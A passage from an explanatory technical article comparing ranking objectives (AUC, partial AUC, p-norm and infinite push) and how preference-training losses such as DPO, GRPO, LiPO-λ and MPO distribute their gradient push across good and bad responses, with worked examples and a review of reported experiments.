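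Σᵢ ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(s(bⱼ) − s(gᵢ))).

On the simulated telescope data, this loss gave nearly the same results as her p-norm push with p = 64.

### A soft maximum from robust optimization

The infinite push depends on a maximum over bad responses, which is hard to train on because the response that attains it can switch abruptly as the scores change. *When AUC meets DRO* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a smooth alternative from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well under any weighting of the examples within set limits.

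Take one good response g, and let ℓⱼ = s(bⱼ) − s(g) be the lead of the bad response bⱼ over it. Imagine an adversary who spreads a total weight of 1 over the n bad responses to make the average lead as large as possible. Without a limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the top-ranked bad response. So the adversary pays a penalty for departing from equal weights, and a constant τ sets its size. The adversary chooses the weights wⱼ that maximize

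Σⱼ wⱼℓⱼ − τ Σⱼ wⱼ log(n wⱼ).

The second sum is the KL divergence between the adversary's weights and equal weights. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the condition that the weights add up to 1, gives

wⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/τ).

The exponential has the same origin as the one in the KL-penalized objective for training a policy, since both problems reward high values and penalize distance from a reference. Now write M for the average of exp(ℓⱼ/τ) over the bad responses. Then log(n wⱼ) = ℓⱼ/τ − log M. On substituting this into the adversary's total, the leads cancel and only τ log M remains. The developer wants that total to be small, so for each good response the objective to maximize is

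−τ log( (1/n) Σⱼ exp((s(bⱼ) − s(g))/τ) ).

The constant τ moves this objective between the average lead and the largest lead. If τ is very large, every ℓⱼ/τ is close to zero. Since exp(x) is about 1 + x for small x, M is about 1 plus the average lead divided by τ, and τ log M is about the average lead. If τ is very small, the largest term dominates M. M is at most exp(ℓ_max/τ) and at least 1/n of that, so τ log M lies between ℓ_max − τ log n and ℓ_max. As τ approaches zero, so does τ log n, and only the top-ranked bad response counts.

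But an average of raw leads differs from AUC, because a scorer can improve the average by widening the gaps in pairs that are already in the right order. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the raw lead with a pairwise loss, such as the logistic loss, so that a large τ gives the usual training loss for AUC. One can check both limits on the two scorers by setting ℓⱼ to 1 for a misordered pair and 0 for a correct one, then averaging τ log M over the four good responses.

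| τ | Loss for scorer A | Loss for scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.233 |
| Close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |

The top row shows 1 − AUC for each scorer, and the bottom row shows the infinite push. The scorers switch order just above τ = 1.

Zhu and colleagues also consider an adversary that can give no bad response more than 1/(nβ) of the weight but faces no other penalty. This adversary spreads the weight evenly over the share β of bad responses with the largest losses. The result is the average loss over that share, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They prove that this equals the training loss for partial AUC up to β, while the version with the KL penalty only approximates it. However, the approximation is smooth, which lets them prove faster convergence.

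### What the extra weight costs

A model trained with a top-weighted objective learns from fewer examples. In the 14-response example, AUC uses 40 pairs and the infinite push uses four, all involving the same bad response. For the soft version, the effective number of examples is commonly measured by 1/Σⱼ wⱼ², which equals n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. Under scorer A, with the losses of 1 and 0 from the table, the effective number of bad responses is 8.4 out of ten at τ = 1, 4.2 at τ = 0.5 and 1.0 at τ = 0.1.

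Results at the top of the ranking vary more than AUC because they depend on so few examples. Li, Jin and Zhou repeated their spam test on thirty random splits of the data. For TopPush, the share of positives at the top averaged 13%, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, while AUC averaged 0.942, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A developer who ran the test only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the top of the ranking.

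In Rudin's simpler guarantee, the number of bad examples needed to estimate the loss within ε grows as (4/ε)^(2p). With ε = 0.1, each increase of p by one multiplies the requirement by 1,600. This is a worst case, and she also proves a bound that grows much more slowly if every available scorer makes sizable errors. Li, Jin and Zhou object that such bounds can become too loose to be informative when p is large. They get a useful guarantee for TopPush by allowing a good response to rank below a small fraction of the bad ones, and bounding the share of good responses that rank below more than that.

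Rudin gives an example of what can go wrong when an objective depends heavily on a small part of the data. Nearly all the bad items lie between −1 and 0 on a line, and nearly all the good items between 0 and 1. The remaining share ε of the items are exceptions, half of them good items between −2 and −1 and half bad items between 1 and 2. The only available scorers are one that rises along the line and one that falls. If ε is 0.001, a training set of 1,000 items has about a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. The rising scorer then ranks the training set perfectly, but on the full population the bad exceptions take all the top places and T is 1, the worst possible value.

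Rudin uses the example to argue for more data, but the example also shows a problem with the infinite push itself. With unlimited data, that objective selects the falling scorer, whose T is 0.999 because the odd good items come first. Its AUC is about 0.002, compared with 0.998 for the rising scorer. The developer would get one good item in a thousand above the bad ones but put almost every other pair in the wrong order. Partial AUC with a moderate β, or the soft version with a moderate τ, avoids this problem.

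Wrong labels are a more common danger. Suppose the response that scorer A ranks first is actually good and a labeler made a mistake. Then A ranks all five good responses above all nine bad ones, while scorer B ranks at least four bad responses above one of the good ones, wherever it places the mislabeled response. A is therefore the better scorer, and choosing by AUC selects it even with the wrong label, while choosing by the p = 2 push, the infinite push or NDCG selects B. Labeling mistakes are also to be expected among high-scoring "bad" responses, because a scorer that has learned something useful will give a good response a high score whatever its label.

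Narasimhan and Agarwal's algorithms can limit the damage from a wrong label by maximizing partial AUC over a range of false positive rates that starts above zero, which leaves out the highest-scored bad responses. With a range from 0.1 to 0.5, scorer A gets 1 and scorer B gets 0.75. But if the label was right, the developer has excluded the error that matters most. Having a second person check the top-ranked bad responses is a better remedy where the developer can afford it, and there are few to check.

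Finally, developers train large models on small batches of data, and a small batch seldom contains the top-ranked bad response. Suppose each batch has all four good responses but only two of the ten bad ones, drawn at random. Scorer A's top-ranked bad response is in one batch out of five, so A's average infinite push loss falls from 1 to 0.20. Scorer B's falls from 0.25 to 0.19, which leaves almost no difference between the scorers. With only one bad response per batch, the average equals the AUC loss, which is 0.100 for A and 0.125 for B, so A again has the lower loss.

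The p-norm push and the soft version have a milder form of this bias, because they apply a curved function to an average estimated from the batch. *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (Wang and Yang, 2022) explains that the straightforward method needs unrealistically large batches to guarantee convergence. For models such as neural networks, ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many comparison items per batch. The paper's algorithm keeps a running average for each example and updates it whenever that example comes up. It converges with batches of any fixed size if the same examples come up repeatedly during training.

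## When the choice between them makes no difference

Scorer A above has the higher AUC and scorer B does better at the top of the ranking, so a developer choosing between them has to decide which matters more. A developer who could build any scorer would rarely face that choice, because the same ranking is best for AUC and for most top-weighted objectives.

### The best ranking at every threshold

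Suppose a developer has 200 answers to the question about mould, 100 good and 100 bad, and can tell apart only four kinds. Labelers disagree, so each kind contains both good and bad answers.

| Kind of response | Good | Bad | Chance of being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a cleaner and gives a safety precaution | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Names a cleaner but gives no precaution | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Gives general advice, such as keeping the room dry | 15 | 30 | 33% |
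| Suggests covering the mould up | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The developer wants to accept as many good responses as possible but no more than 20 bad ones. The first kind contains 20 good responses for each bad one, the second about 2.2, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.1. The best plan is to accept only the first two kinds, which gives 80 good responses and exactly 20 bad ones. Replacing some of these with responses of the third or fourth kind would lose at least about 2.2 good responses for each bad one removed and gain at most 0.5 for each bad one added.

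The same argument works for any limit on bad responses. It is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1930s result on how a statistical test can detect the most true cases at a given false-alarm rate. If η(x) is the probability that response x is good, the number of good responses per bad one rises with η, so ranking by η gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point.

A ranking whose ROC curve is highest at every false positive rate maximizes both AUC and partial AUC. In this example, the best AUC is 0.862 and the best partial AUC with β = 0.1 is 0.431.

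A ranking that maximizes partial AUC may not maximize AUC. Swapping the last two kinds leaves partial AUC at 0.431 but lowers AUC to 0.802. Clémençon and colleagues prove a general result about objectives that weight each good response according to its rank. If the weight never falls toward the top of the list, ranking by η is optimal. If the weight rises at every step, as it does for AUC, only scorers that follow the order of η are optimal. So with unlimited data and flexibility, maximizing AUC also maximizes partial AUC, but maximizing partial AUC may leave the lower part of the list in any order.

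### How far this extends to the p-norm push

Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, prove that ranking by η also minimizes Rudin's p-norm push for every p if the loss counts mistakes directly. For each bad response, κ is 1 minus the height of the ROC curve at that response's score, so a higher curve lowers κ. Ranking by η is still optimal if any other increasing function replaces the power.

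The proof assumes a smooth ROC curve, which rules out ties. This matters if a tie counts as half a mistake, because a scorer that gives every response the same score can then have a lower loss than one without ties. Suppose the labels are pure noise, so no scorer can separate good from bad. With p = 2, the loss is the average of κ². The scorer that gives every response the same score has κ = 1/2 throughout, so its loss is 1/4. Without ties, κ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the loss is 1/3.

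Menon's *The risk of trivial solutions in bipartite top ranking* proves that this happens for the infinite push whenever every response has some chance of either label. In the table, even the best kind includes two bad responses. They outscore 60% of the good responses and tie with the other 40%, so T is 0.8 with ties counted as half. Giving all 200 responses the same score lowers T to 0.5. If ties count as full mistakes, T is 1 for every scorer, so the objective can't distinguish between them. Menon also shows that common smooth versions of the infinite push have the same flaw, and that more data makes it worse because training gets closer to the useless optimum. The flaw disappears if each response is always good or always bad, as when a program checks the answer.

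Menon and Williamson's result for smooth losses is narrower. With the exponential loss and a finite set of possible responses, the best scorer for the p-norm push is

s(x) = log(η(x)/(1 − η(x))) / (p + 1) + any constant.

Every p gives the same order, but a larger p moves the scores closer together. The gap between the scores of the first two kinds in the table is 1.10 with p = 1 and 0.44 with p = 4. A developer who used these scores as rewards would need a smaller β with a larger p to get the same policy. For other smooth losses, the best scorer seems to depend on the data in a more complicated way, and Menon and Williamson don't prove that this scorer always keeps the order of η.

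### Two ROC curves that cross

The objectives can favor different scorers when no available scorer can produce the shared ranking. Suppose each available scorer can check only one thing. One checks for a safety precaution, so it ranks the first kind above the other three, which tie. Another checks for the name of a cleaner, so it ranks the first two kinds above the last two.

| Scorer | AUC | Partial AUC, β = 0.1 |
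|---|---|---|
| Checks for a precaution | 0.690 | 0.380 |
| Checks for a cleaner | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Ranks by η | 0.862 | 0.431 |

The first two ROC curves cross where about 11% of bad responses get through. The precaution scorer accepts more good responses below that rate, and the cleaner scorer accepts more above it. A developer who compares scorers by AUC chooses the cleaner scorer, while one who uses partial AUC chooses the precaution scorer. The ranking by η is at least as good as either scorer at every rate, but neither developer can use it.

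Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Suppose a model can learn both checks, one at a time, starting with the one that improves its objective more. Training for AUC starts with the cleaner, and training for partial AUC starts with the precaution. Both models have the same ranking after the second check, but they differ if the developer stops training after the first. Neural networks don't learn in such distinct steps, but the objective still influences which errors training corrects first.

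More data removes only some of the differences. Clémençon and colleagues show that a scorer falls short of the best possible performance by at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from limited data, and it halves when the number of labelled responses quadruples. The second is the gap between the best possible ranking and the best one that the available scorers can produce, which more data does not reduce.

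Menon and Williamson also show what the p-norm push emphasizes when scorers are limited. They start from an earlier result by Ertekin and Rudin about linear scorers, which add up weighted features. For these scorers, the p-norm push with the exponential loss has the same solution as a loss that treats each response separately. That loss is a weighted mixture of classification problems, and the task in each is to decide whether η is above a given threshold. With p = 1, the thresholds 0.1 and 0.9 have equal weight. With p = 3, the threshold at 0.9 has three times as much weight as the one at 0.1, and this ratio approaches nine as p grows without limit.

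A smooth loss that isn't consistent with AUC, such as the hinge loss, can also prevent agreement, even with unlimited data.

### Ranking only the best responses

Clémençon and Vayatis (2007), in *Ranking the Best Instances*, study the case where a developer cares only about the fixed fraction of responses with the highest η. An ideal scorer puts these first, in order of η, and the rest below them in any order. Every scorer that ranks all responses by η is therefore ideal, but so are many that order the lower responses differently.

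They show that finding the best responses and ranking them are not separate tasks. If a developer only minimized ranking mistakes within the top four, four bad responses could fill those places without any mistake being counted, because there would be no good-bad pairs to put in the wrong order. Their local AUC avoids this by measuring the chance that a random good response both reaches the top fraction and outscores a random bad one. They prove that the ideal scorers maximize this measure.

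They also criticize a version of partial AUC that stops at a fixed share of *all* responses. Suppose it stops after the top four in the earlier pool of four good and ten bad responses. A perfect ranking has no bad responses in its top four, so the area has zero width and the score is 0. Scorer B has one bad response in its top four and gets 0.075. Local AUC orders them correctly, giving the perfect ranking 1 and scorer B 0.75. The partial AUC used above stops at a fixed share of *bad* responses, so it doesn't have this problem.

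### How close to the best ranking is close enough?

No real scorer ranks exactly by η, so it matters how quickly the objectives come to agree as a scorer improves. A scorer's regret on an objective is its shortfall from the best possible value. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, proves that a small regret on an ordinary loss for single responses, such as the logistic or squared loss, guarantees a small regret on AUC. Gao and Zhou's finding that training doesn't need pairs therefore extends to standard logistic regression if the model can approximate any scorer and the developer suitably controls overfitting.

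Agarwal builds on a bound by Kotłowski and colleagues for a logistic loss that gives the good and bad classes equal total weight. If the regret on that loss is ε, the regret on AUC is at most 2√ε, as in Gao and Zhou's bound for pairs. The weights depend on the true share of good responses, which the developer usually doesn't know. Agarwal's bounds apply directly to the ordinary losses.

A guarantee for AUC also gives a weaker one for partial AUC. No scorer's ROC curve rises above the best curve, so the area between the two curves over the left-hand part can't exceed the total area between them. Partial AUC divides the left-hand area by β, so its regret is at most the AUC regret divided by β. If AUC is within 0.01 of its best value, partial AUC with β = 0.1 is within 0.1 of its best value, but with β = 0.01 there is no guarantee. To guarantee 0.1 at that smaller β, AUC must be within 0.001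 of its best value, and Kotłowski's bound ensures this only if the excess loss is at most 0.00000025. These are worst cases, but they show how much more accurate a scorer must be before the choice of objective stops mattering near the top.

### Are language models flexible enough?

The theorems imply that a model that ranked exactly by η would be optimal for AUC, partial AUC and the direct p-norm push without ties. Large language models have enough parameters to represent an enormous range of rankings, so they might come close to this shared optimum whatever the objective. Whether real models come close enough is a matter of judgement, and there are several reasons for doubt.

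Because labels are limited, a flexible model may rank every response in its training data correctly, especially if each response appears only once. AUC and the top-weighted objectives then all reach their best values on that data. How the model ranks new responses depends on the starting model, the smooth loss and when training stops, so models trained for different objectives can still rank new responses differently.

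Faulty labels can also produce the wrong ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) explains that a scorer trained on such labels maximizes AUC by ranking examples by their chance of being labeled good, which may not match their order by true quality. If labelers often approve fluent but false answers, both kinds of objective can lead a perfectly flexible model to the same bad ranking.

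*Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (Clémençon and Achab, 2018) shows that a single best ranking does not always exist when quality is graded on a scale. Suppose one kind of response always gets 3 out of 5, while another gets 5 half the time and 1 half the time. If 3 counts as good, the first kind should rank higher, but if only 4 and above count, the second should. In such cases, the best ranking depends on the cutoff between good and bad, even for a developer with unlimited data.

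However flexible a policy is, the KL limit on training restricts how far it can reorder responses by likelihood. In the exact solution, the implicit rewards still follow the reward model's order for any β. If the reference model gives a bad response probability a and a good one a smaller probability b, making them equally likely requires a KL divergence of at least −log(1 − (√a − √b)²). This is about 0.27 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and about 0.0017 for 0.02 and 0.01. If no other responses lie between the two in either pair, correcting either pair raises AUC by the same amount. With a tight KL limit, a developer maximizing AUC would correct the second pair because it requires less divergence, while one who cared about the top-ranked bad response would need to correct the first.

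The theorems concern averages over the kinds of responses that supplied the labels, so they have little bearing on responses unlike any in the data. Suppose the reference model gives the rude answer about dirty bathrooms once in 50,000 responses, as in the earlier example. A labelled sample of 10,000 responses would probably not include it, and then its reward score would not affect AUC or partial AUC on the sample. But if the reward model scores it 10β above all other responses, and those all score about the same, the exact KL-penalized solution produces it about 31% of the time. Labelling fresh responses from the policy as it changes would probably help more than switching ranking objectives.

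## Which responses the common training losses push on

Developers stop training long before a model reaches the best possible ranking, so it matters which responses each training step moves most. For any loss L, a step moves the score sᵢ of response i in the direction that lowers L, by an amount proportional to the slope ∂L/∂sᵢ. In most of this section, the score is the implicit reward. The push on response i is −∂L/∂sᵢ, which is positive if the step raises the score and negative if it lowers it.

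The losses below depend only on the gaps between scores, so for each prompt the total upward push equals the total downward push. The losses differ in how they divide those totals among the responses. Differences in overall size matter less, because a developer can offset them with the learning rate. This analysis assumes that each score can move independently. In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so raising one response's score also moves the scores of similar responses.

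Suppose a prompt has two good responses with scores of 2 and −1, and two bad ones with scores of 0 and −3. Three of the four good-bad pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.75. The one mistake is that the bad response at 0 outranks the good response at −1.

### DPO on every good-bad pair

If a developer applies DPO to every good-bad pair, the loss for a prompt is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(1 + e^(−(s(gᵢ) − s(bⱼ)))).

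The slope of ln(1 + e^(−t)) is −σ(−t). Each pair therefore pushes its good response up and its bad response down by σ(s(bⱼ) − s(gᵢ)), the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong order. In the example, the misordered pair contributes 0.73, the two pairs with a lead of 2 contribute 0.12 each, and the pair with a lead of 5 contributes 0.007. In total, the good response at −1 gets an upward push of 0.85 and the one at 2 gets 0.13. The bad response at 0 gets a downward push of 0.85 and the one at −3 gets 0.13.

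When the gaps are wide, σ is close to 1 for a misordered pair and close to 0 for a correct one, so the push on a bad response is roughly the number of good responses it outranks. A bad response ranked above ten good ones gets about 10 times the push of a bad response ranked above one. Under the p-norm push with p = 2, the ratio would be about 100. All-pairs DPO is therefore a smooth version of AUC, as expected from the logistic loss.

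Developers often train on fewer pairs. If they draw one good-bad pair at random for each prompt, the average push is the same as before, apart from a constant. But Gupta and colleagues note that standard versions of DPO use only the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses to each prompt. If the bad response at −3 in the example has the lowest rating, the bad response at 0 never enters the loss, even though it is the one that outranks a good response.

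### GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The policy writes several solutions to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the solution's advantage, which determines whether training pushes the solution's probability up or down, and how strongly.

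If a share p of the solutions is correct, the average reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p). A correct solution's advantage is √((1 − p)/p), and an incorrect one's is −√(p/(1 − p)). With one correct solution out of eight, the correct one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each incorrect one gets −0.38. With seven correct out of eight, each correct one gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65.

In *DisCO*, Li and colleagues use these values to rewrite GRPO's objective. Correct solutions make up a share p of the total, and p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). Incorrect ones make up a share 1 − p, and (1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) is also √(p(1 − p)). The same factor therefore comes out of both parts. Their Proposition 1 says that, apart from the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the average over questions of

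√(p(1 − p)) · (mean score of correct solutions − mean score of incorrect solutions).

In GRPO, the score is the average probability ratio across a solution's tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than the implicit reward. Each token's ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the solution. GRPO caps the ratio at 1 + ε in correct solutions and sets a floor of 1 − ε in incorrect ones. Once a token's probability has moved that far in the intended direction, the loss stops pushing it until the next round of sampling.

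The difference between the two means is the average lead of good responses over bad ones across all good-bad pairs. It is related to AUC but, unlike AUC, it also grows when the gap widens in a correctly ordered pair. GRPO's push also doesn't depend on where a response ranks. In the four-response example, p is 1/2, so all four responses are pushed equally hard, including the two that are already in the right place. All-pairs DPO gives 87% of the upward push to the good response that is ranked too low, while GRPO gives it 50%.

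GRPO puts some emphasis on likely mistakes because it samples from the current policy. If the policy makes one kind of mistake 30% of the time, a group of eight solutions contains it 2.4 times on average. A mistake with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 125 groups and gets no direct push in the others. Common mistakes therefore get more of the total push, even though the formula treats every incorrect solution in a group alike.

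The factor √(p(1 − p)) changes how much weight each question gets, but not the balance between responses to the same question. It is 0.5 when half the solutions are correct, 0.3 when 10% or 90% are, and zero when all or none are. Li and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because training makes little use of the rare correct solutions to hard questions. They find the same factor in DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is p(1 − p). This increases the imbalance relative to a question with p = 0.5, although Li and colleagues write that it reduces it. A question with p = 0.1 gets 60% as much weight as that question under GRPO, but only 36% as much under Dr. GRPO. Their own method, DisCO, drops the factor and replaces the average over incorrect solutions with a soft maximum.

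### DPO with several rejected responses

A developer with one good response g and several bad ones can put them all into a single comparison. Suppose someone picks a response from the pool, and the chance of picking each one is proportional to e^s. The loss is minus the log of the chance of picking the good one:

ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(s(bⱼ) − s(g))).

With one bad response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, derive its gradient for models that read images. In their case the rejected items are pictures that don't match the answer, but the algebra is the same for text. The downward push on the bad response bⱼ is

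e^(s(bⱼ)) / (e^(s(g)) + Σₖ e^(s(bₖ))).

Suppose the good response scores 0 and three bad ones score 2, 0 and −2. All-pairs DPO pushes the bad ones down by 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, so the highest-scoring one is pushed about seven times as hard as the lowest. The loss that compares all four responses at once pushes the bad ones down by 0.78, 0.10 and 0.014, a ratio of about 55, because each extra point of score multiplies a bad response's push by e, about 2.7.

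This makes the loss top-weighted. Summed over several good responses, the loss is Rudin's convex relative of DCG. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which compares each response with all the worse ones together. When answers are either right or wrong, GraphDPO's main loss is the formula above averaged over the good responses.

In the four-response example, the summed loss gives 95% of the downward push to the bad response at 0, compared with 87% under all-pairs DPO. The good responses get nearly the same shares of the upward push as before, 86% for the one at −1 and 14% for the one at 2. Each good response has its own term in the sum, so a high score for one doesn't reduce the push on the other.

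### LiPO-λ

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, treat preference training as the search engine problem of ordering a whole list. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is all-pairs DPO with a weight on each pair:

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rⱼ)|.

Here rᵢ is the response's current rank by implicit reward, and Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1, where ψᵢ is a quality label between 0 and 1. The weight is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped ranks. Each pair's push is the DPO push multiplied by this weight.

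The second factor makes the loss weight mistakes more heavily near the top of the ranking. In a list of eight, a mistake between first and second place gets about 21 times the push of one between seventh and eighth, if the score gaps and labels are the same. In the four-response example, with labels of 1 and 0, the bad response at 0 gets 92% of the downward push. The good response at 2 gets 31% of the upward push, up from 13% under all-pairs DPO, because every pair that includes the top place has a large weight.

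The first factor depends on how far apart the labels are. Liu and colleagues compare a list of responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plain DPO treats the two lists alike, but LiPO-λ gives the best-worst pair about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. This weighting makes sense if the labels are reliable, since a difference of 0.02 may be noise.

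Liu and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters on eight responses per prompt, then had a larger model compare its output with reference answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, LiPO-λ won 68.3% of comparisons and all-pairs DPO won 67.1%, each with a margin of error of about one point. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 47.9% and 44.8%. Because LiPO-λ uses label sizes as well as ranks, these gains don't show how much the emphasis on top-ranked responses contributes by itself. In a further test, using both factors worked better than using either alone.

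### Multi-Preference Optimization

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) is the set-level method of Gupta and colleagues introduced earlier. Let A be the sum of e^s over the good responses and B the sum over the bad ones. The loss is

−log(A / (A + B)).

The resulting pushes are

- on a good response, up by e^s · B / (A(A + B));
- on a bad response, down by e^s / (A + B).

In the four-response example, A = e² + e^(−1) ≈ 7.76 and B = e⁰ + e^(−3) ≈ 1.05, so the loss is ln(8.81/7.76) ≈ 0.127. The good response at 2 gets an upward push of 0.114, which is e³ ≈ 20 times the push of 0.006 on the good response at −1. Yet the response at 2 already ranks first, while the one at −1 ranks below a bad response. All-pairs DPO pushes harder on the response at −1 (0.85) than on the one at 2 (0.13).

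The table gives each response's share of the total push in its direction. Among the bad responses, the one at 0 gets 0.114 of the downward push and the one at −3 gets 0.006.

| Loss | Good at 2 | Good at −1 | Bad at 0 | Bad at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 13% | 87% | 87% | 13% |
| GRPO | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DPO with several rejected responses, summed | 14% | 86% | 95% | 5% |
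| LiPO-λ | 31% | 69% | 92% | 8% |
| MPO | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

MPO puts the most weight on the highest-scored responses in both the good and bad sets. Its loss equals ln(1 + e^(−(log A − log B))), which is the DPO loss for a single pair with scores log A and log B. A and B are sums of exponentials, so their logs are close to the largest score in each set; here log A is 2.05 and log B is 0.05. MPO therefore roughly compares the best-scored good response with the best-scored bad one. The infinite push is stricter because it counts every good response that fails to beat the top-ranked bad one.

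One strong good response can therefore keep the set-level loss low almost by itself. If the weaker good response's score fell from −1 to −10, the MPO loss would rise only from 0.127 to 0.133, while the all-pairs DPO loss, summed over the four pairs, would rise from 1.6 to 17.1. The set-level loss also barely pushes on the lowest-scored bad response, however harmful that response would be.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If β is 1 and the reference model assigns all four responses equal probability, A/(A + B) is the chance that a response drawn from this pool is good, which is 88% here. A user who receives a single good answer doesn't mind if the policy gives another good one little probability. But for a request with several legitimate answers, such as advice on a moral question, a developer may want the policy to keep more than one of them likely.

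*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set-level loss for recommender systems, which should find every item a user would like. With k good responses, the push on each is 1 − k · e^s/(A + B). In the example, this pushes the good response at −1 up by 0.92 and the good response at 2 down by 0.68, because the response at 2 has more than half of the total weight. Raising only one good response isn't enough to minimize this loss, but the loss can lower the score of an excellent answer.

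The differences in the table also depend on how far apart the scores are. Gupta and colleagues mostly used β = 0.01, where a score gap of 3 would mean that training had changed the odds between two responses by a factor of e^300. A factor of e^30 would give a gap of 0.3, and MPO would then push the higher of two good responses only 1.35 times as hard as the lower. When all scores are equal, as they are at the start of training, every loss in the table except LiPO-λ pushes equally hard on the two good responses, and equally hard on the two bad ones. The example shows the direction in which MPO differs from AUC, but it exaggerates the size of the difference at such a small β.

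### The extra weight for outliers

W-MPO, the weighted form of MPO, uses the size of each reward as well as the label. It splits the responses at their mean reward, as described earlier, so some count as good even when all of them are harmful, unless every reward is the same. W-MPO then multiplies each e^s in the loss by

exp(α · |reward − mean reward|).

The loss's push on a response grows by the same factor relative to its push on the others in the set. Gupta and colleagues argue that the model learns most from very good and very bad responses, and that a noisy reward model is most likely to put a response in the wrong set when its reward is near the mean.

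Suppose the good responses at 2 and −1 have rewards of 7 and 9, and the bad responses at 0 and −3 have rewards of 5 and 1. The mean is 5.5, so the responses split into good and bad as before. With α = 1, the bad response at −3 now gets 73% of the downward push instead of 5%, because its reward is the furthest from the mean. The good response at −1 gets 27% of the upward push instead of 5%. W-MPO can therefore concentrate the downward push on a terrible response that the policy already ranks low, which neither AUC nor a top-weighted objective would do. This depends on the reward model giving that response a low reward. It also reduces the top-ranked bad response's share of the downward push from 95% to 27%.

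In practice, the effect is probably much weaker. Gupta and colleagues recommend α = 10, but their published code also multiplies the bonus by β. With β = 0.01, each point of reward adds only 0.1 to the exponent, and the bad response at −3 gets 7% of the downward push. If all four scores were equal, it would get about 1.5 times the push of the other bad response. An appendix to the paper defines the weight differently, as the reward minus the mean, without the absolute value. That version would give the worst responses the least weight, but the main text and the code use the absolute value.

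### The claim about bias

Gupta and colleagues also prove that using more responses per prompt reduces what they call alignment bias. For a measurable attribute such as length, this bias is the gap between the attribute's average in the trained model's responses and its average over all acceptable responses. With n good responses per prompt, the expected bias is at most σ/√n, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among the acceptable responses to any prompt. If σ is 100 words, the bound is 100 words with one good response and 50 with four.

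The proof is the usual argument that a larger sample gives a more accurate average. It assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of the good responses it saw. There is no reason to expect this from MPO, which gives more push to good responses with high scores than to those with low scores. The proof also assumes that the good responses are a random sample of acceptable ones, but in practice a reward model selects them. If the reward model scores long answers higher, more samples won't remove that bias. The argument also uses nothing specific to MPO, so it would apply equally to all-pairs DPO.

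### How well MPO works

The experiments are better evidence for MPO than the theorem is. For the offline tests, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models that are now old, on example conversations. They then trained both models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed opponent. The table gives win rates corrected for length, since judges tend to favor longer answers.

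| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| DPO on all pairs of responses | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| MPO with the best response against the other three | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| W-MPO | 20.3% | 20.1% |

The second and fourth rows compare all-pairs DPO with the set-level loss on the same responses, and MPO scores 3.5 and 2.1 points higher. All-pairs DPO does worse than ordinary DPO even though it uses more of the data. It also compares good responses with each other and bad ones with each other, so it isn't a pure test of AUC. The loss in the third row is the one for several rejected responses, but it counts the second-best response as bad, which may explain why it does worse than MPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the differences nearly disappear. With Llama, DPO scored 18.5%, MPO 18.4% and W-MPO 18.5%.

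In a second set of tests, instruction-tuned versions of the two models wrote five new responses to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and MPO used the top two as the good set and the bottom two as the bad set. With Llama, the length-corrected win rate was 40.3% for DPO, 49.0% for MPO and 52.1% for W-MPO. With Mistral, the figures were 26.8%, 28.2% and 29.5%, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. The Llama gain is large, but Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figures from another paper instead of training DPO themselves, so some of the gain may come from a different reward model or different responses.

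After three rounds of MPO training, with fresh responses in each, Llama's win rate reached 53.8%. A rival method that also trains in rounds reached 38.8%, but that figure also came from another paper. In other tests, MPO improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight. It also beat DPO when both had the same training time, even though each MPO step takes longer.

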